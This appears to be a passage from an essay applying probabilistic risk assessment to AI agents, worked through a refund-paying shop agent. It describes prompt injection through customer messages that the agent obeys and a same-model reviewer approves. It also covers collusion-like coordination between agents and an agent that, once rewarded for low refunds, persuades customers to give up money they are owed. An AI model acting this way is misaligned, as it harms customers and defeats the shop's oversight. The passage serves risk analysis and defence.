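The case study on self-driving cars shows that an analysis of agents would need data on how much the agents are used as well as how often they fail. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements in California and Zoox reported 58, but Waymo had only 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For agents, the equivalent of miles would be hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues found no long-term public records that combine such figures with failures.

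### An agent that pays refunds

Both adaptations are easier to apply to an agent with one job. For example, an online shop might let an agent decide on refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the shop's policy, and can instruct the payment service to return the money. A second agent running the same model reviews each refund. Ordinary software then checks that the warehouse has received the goods, except for cheap items that customers may keep.

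This narrow job provides most of what was missing at the start. A refund is either right or wrong under the shop's policy, and the million messages a year form an operational profile. The shop also has to make sure its supplier doesn't replace the model without warning.

Three rows of the FMEA might look like this, with the effects added:

| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
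| Agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message | 2 and 3 | Model confuses the customer's text with the shop's orders | Shop pays for goods that nobody returned | Reviewing agent; warehouse check |
| Agent applies an old policy | 1 | Outdated document in the collection | Customer doesn't get money they are owed | Delete old versions |
| Agent pays twice | 2 | Payment service responds too slowly and the agent tries again | Customer gets double the amount | Payment service accepts each refund number only once |

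The second row resembles a real case that Pan and colleagues cite, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about fares for bereaved passengers.

PRA for AI adds a hazard that isn't in these rows. If the shop rewards the agent for keeping refunds low, the agent may become very good at persuading customers to give up money they are owed, without lying or breaking a rule. An assessor would find this hazard by asking what happens if the agent is unusually persuasive.

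For the event tree, the team chooses the first row. In the next two tables, **J** marks a number that rests on judgement:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a hidden instruction | 20,000 a year **J** | Security staff's guess |
| Agent obeys | 0.05 | 50 of 1,000 staged messages |
| Reviewer approves, if the agent has obeyed | 0.6 | 30 of those 50 messages |
| Warehouse check doesn't apply | 0.1 **J** | Customers may keep a tenth of all items, and the team assumes that fraudsters choose items at random |

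| Agent | Reviewer | Warehouse check | Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Not needed | Not needed | No wrong refund | 19,000 **J** |
| Obeys | Stops the refund | Not needed | No wrong refund | 400 **J** |
| Obeys | Approves | Blocks the refund | No wrong refund | 540 **J** |
| Obeys | Approves | Doesn't apply | Wrong refund | 60 **J** |

Every number in the last column is marked J because it was calculated by multiplying a guess by a test result, so it is also a guess. The tested values also depend on how closely the staged messages resemble real ones.

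At $80 each, the 60 wrong refunds cost $4,800 a year (**J**). The severity scale of PRA for AI starts at $10 million, so the framework's bands are of no use to the shop.

The estimate depends heavily on the guesses. If there were between 2,000 and 100,000 planted messages, the shop would pay between 6 and 300 wrong refunds. If fraudsters also learned to choose only items they are allowed to keep, the upper figure would be 3,000. An average over all orders is a poor guide because fraudsters, unlike relays, look for the weak point in a safety system.

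The tree is still useful for comparing improvements to this agent. Halving the share of planted messages that the agent obeys would halve the wrong refunds they cause, however many arrive. But the tree can't show whether to work on hidden instructions or double payments first. Even if the shop's records show 120 double payments a year, the answer depends on a guess about how many planted messages will arrive.

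Replacing this guess with data would take the shop fairly little work. If its staff read 2,000 randomly chosen messages and found 40 with hidden instructions, the yearly total would probably be between 14,000 and 27,000. That estimate would hold until the fraudsters changed their methods.

### Why a copy is a weak safeguard

If the team had not tested the reviewer, it might have multiplied 0.05 by 0.05 and concluded that one planted message in 400 fools both agents. In the test, 30 of 1,000 planted messages fooled both, 12 times the calculated rate.

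A language model's answers are partly random, so two copies can respond differently to the same message. This gives the reviewer some value that the baler's second camera lacked. But the chance of being fooled depends on the message, and this chance is the same for both copies. If p is that chance for a particular message, then on average

P(both fooled) = (average of p)² + variance of p.

The second term is zero only if every message is equally likely to fool the model. Suppose that 6% of the planted messages are skilfully written and fool the model 70% of the time, while the rest fool it 0.85% of the time. The average is the familiar 0.05, but both copies fail together with probability

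0.06 × 0.7² + 0.94 × 0.0085² ≈ 0.029.

In the beta-factor model, this would correspond to a β of about 0.59. Adding further copies helps only slowly:

| Copies that must all be fooled | Probability if independent | Probability with skilful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.010 |

With five copies, the assumption of independence makes the shop look more than 30,000 times safer than it is.

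The formula still assumes that the copies work separately. If the reviewer reads only the first agent's summary, the summary may leave out the suspicious passage or repeat the hidden instruction. Interacting agents may also coordinate in ways that resemble collusion, according to research that Pan and colleagues cite.

Pan and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which agents based on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the agents fail independently. They recommend asking whether each additional agent contributes new evidence or a meaningful check. The shop's reviewer contributes little because it reads the same message with the same model. The warehouse check adds new evidence because it shows whether the goods have arrived, which no message can alter. Pan and colleagues also want every action compared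 with its original authorisation by a separate mechanism that the agent can't disable. In the shop, this could be a fixed limit on refunds per customer.

A model from another developer would probably be a better reviewer than a copy, but the shop would have to test both on the same messages to find out how much better.

### Arguments for and against explicit estimates

SaferAI argues for quantifying AI risk in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post that compares AI today with nuclear power before 1975, when the NRC published WASH-1400, the first systematic application of PRA to reactor safety. Critics attacked the study's estimates, and the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main contributors to accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events. The study also forced engineers to write down their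 assumptions, so that others could dispute them one by one.

SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. For one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine security experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers. They estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage with a language model that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their differences and estimated again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

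The model suggests that, without AI, attackers find it harder to gain higher access rights on a computer than to spread to other computers on the network, but that with the best AI of late 2025, spreading is harder. If this is true, a company could use it to decide which stage to defend. However, SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, and it advises against using the estimates directly for decisions without further validation. SaferAI also treats the factors as independent and assumes that defenders don't improve.

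Critics of such estimates say that numbers without failure data give a false impression of precision. Khlaaf's objection to failure rates for trained models is stronger here, because the analyst also has to guess the operational profile. A reader of SaferAI's post supports asking experts for their reasons but suspects that they would estimate the yearly damage better if asked for it directly, because multiplying their guesses adds little. Modeling adds more in a nuclear PRA, which combines records of pumps and valves to estimate the frequency of an accident that may never have happened. In the cyberattack model, many of the inputs are as uncertain as the result.

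Whether breaking an estimate into factors helps depends on how the errors are related. Suppose a model multiplies five factors and experts typically misjudge each one threefold. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. If the experts overestimate AI's usefulness to attackers threefold at every stage, the product will be too high by a factor of 243. People who share a general opinion about AI could easily make the second kind of error, but writing the factors down would at least let an outsider see where they made it.

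Little is known about how closely experts agree when they estimate such risks. SaferAI's post doesn't report how far apart its nine experts were. It does compare their estimates with those of language models, which gave fairly similar probabilities but more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Agreement between the experts and the models doesn't show that either is right. In the method described by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors make separate estimates before discussing them. A record of those first estimates would show how much the assessors differed. Later estimates would show this less clearly, because the discussion is meant to bring them closer together.

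A better test would be to have several teams assess the same refund agent independently, then compare their forecasts with the shop's accounts a year later. Wrong refunds happen often enough for this. No such comparison is possible for the catastrophes at the top of the severity scale, and a team's record on refunds would be only weak evidence of its skill at predicting them.
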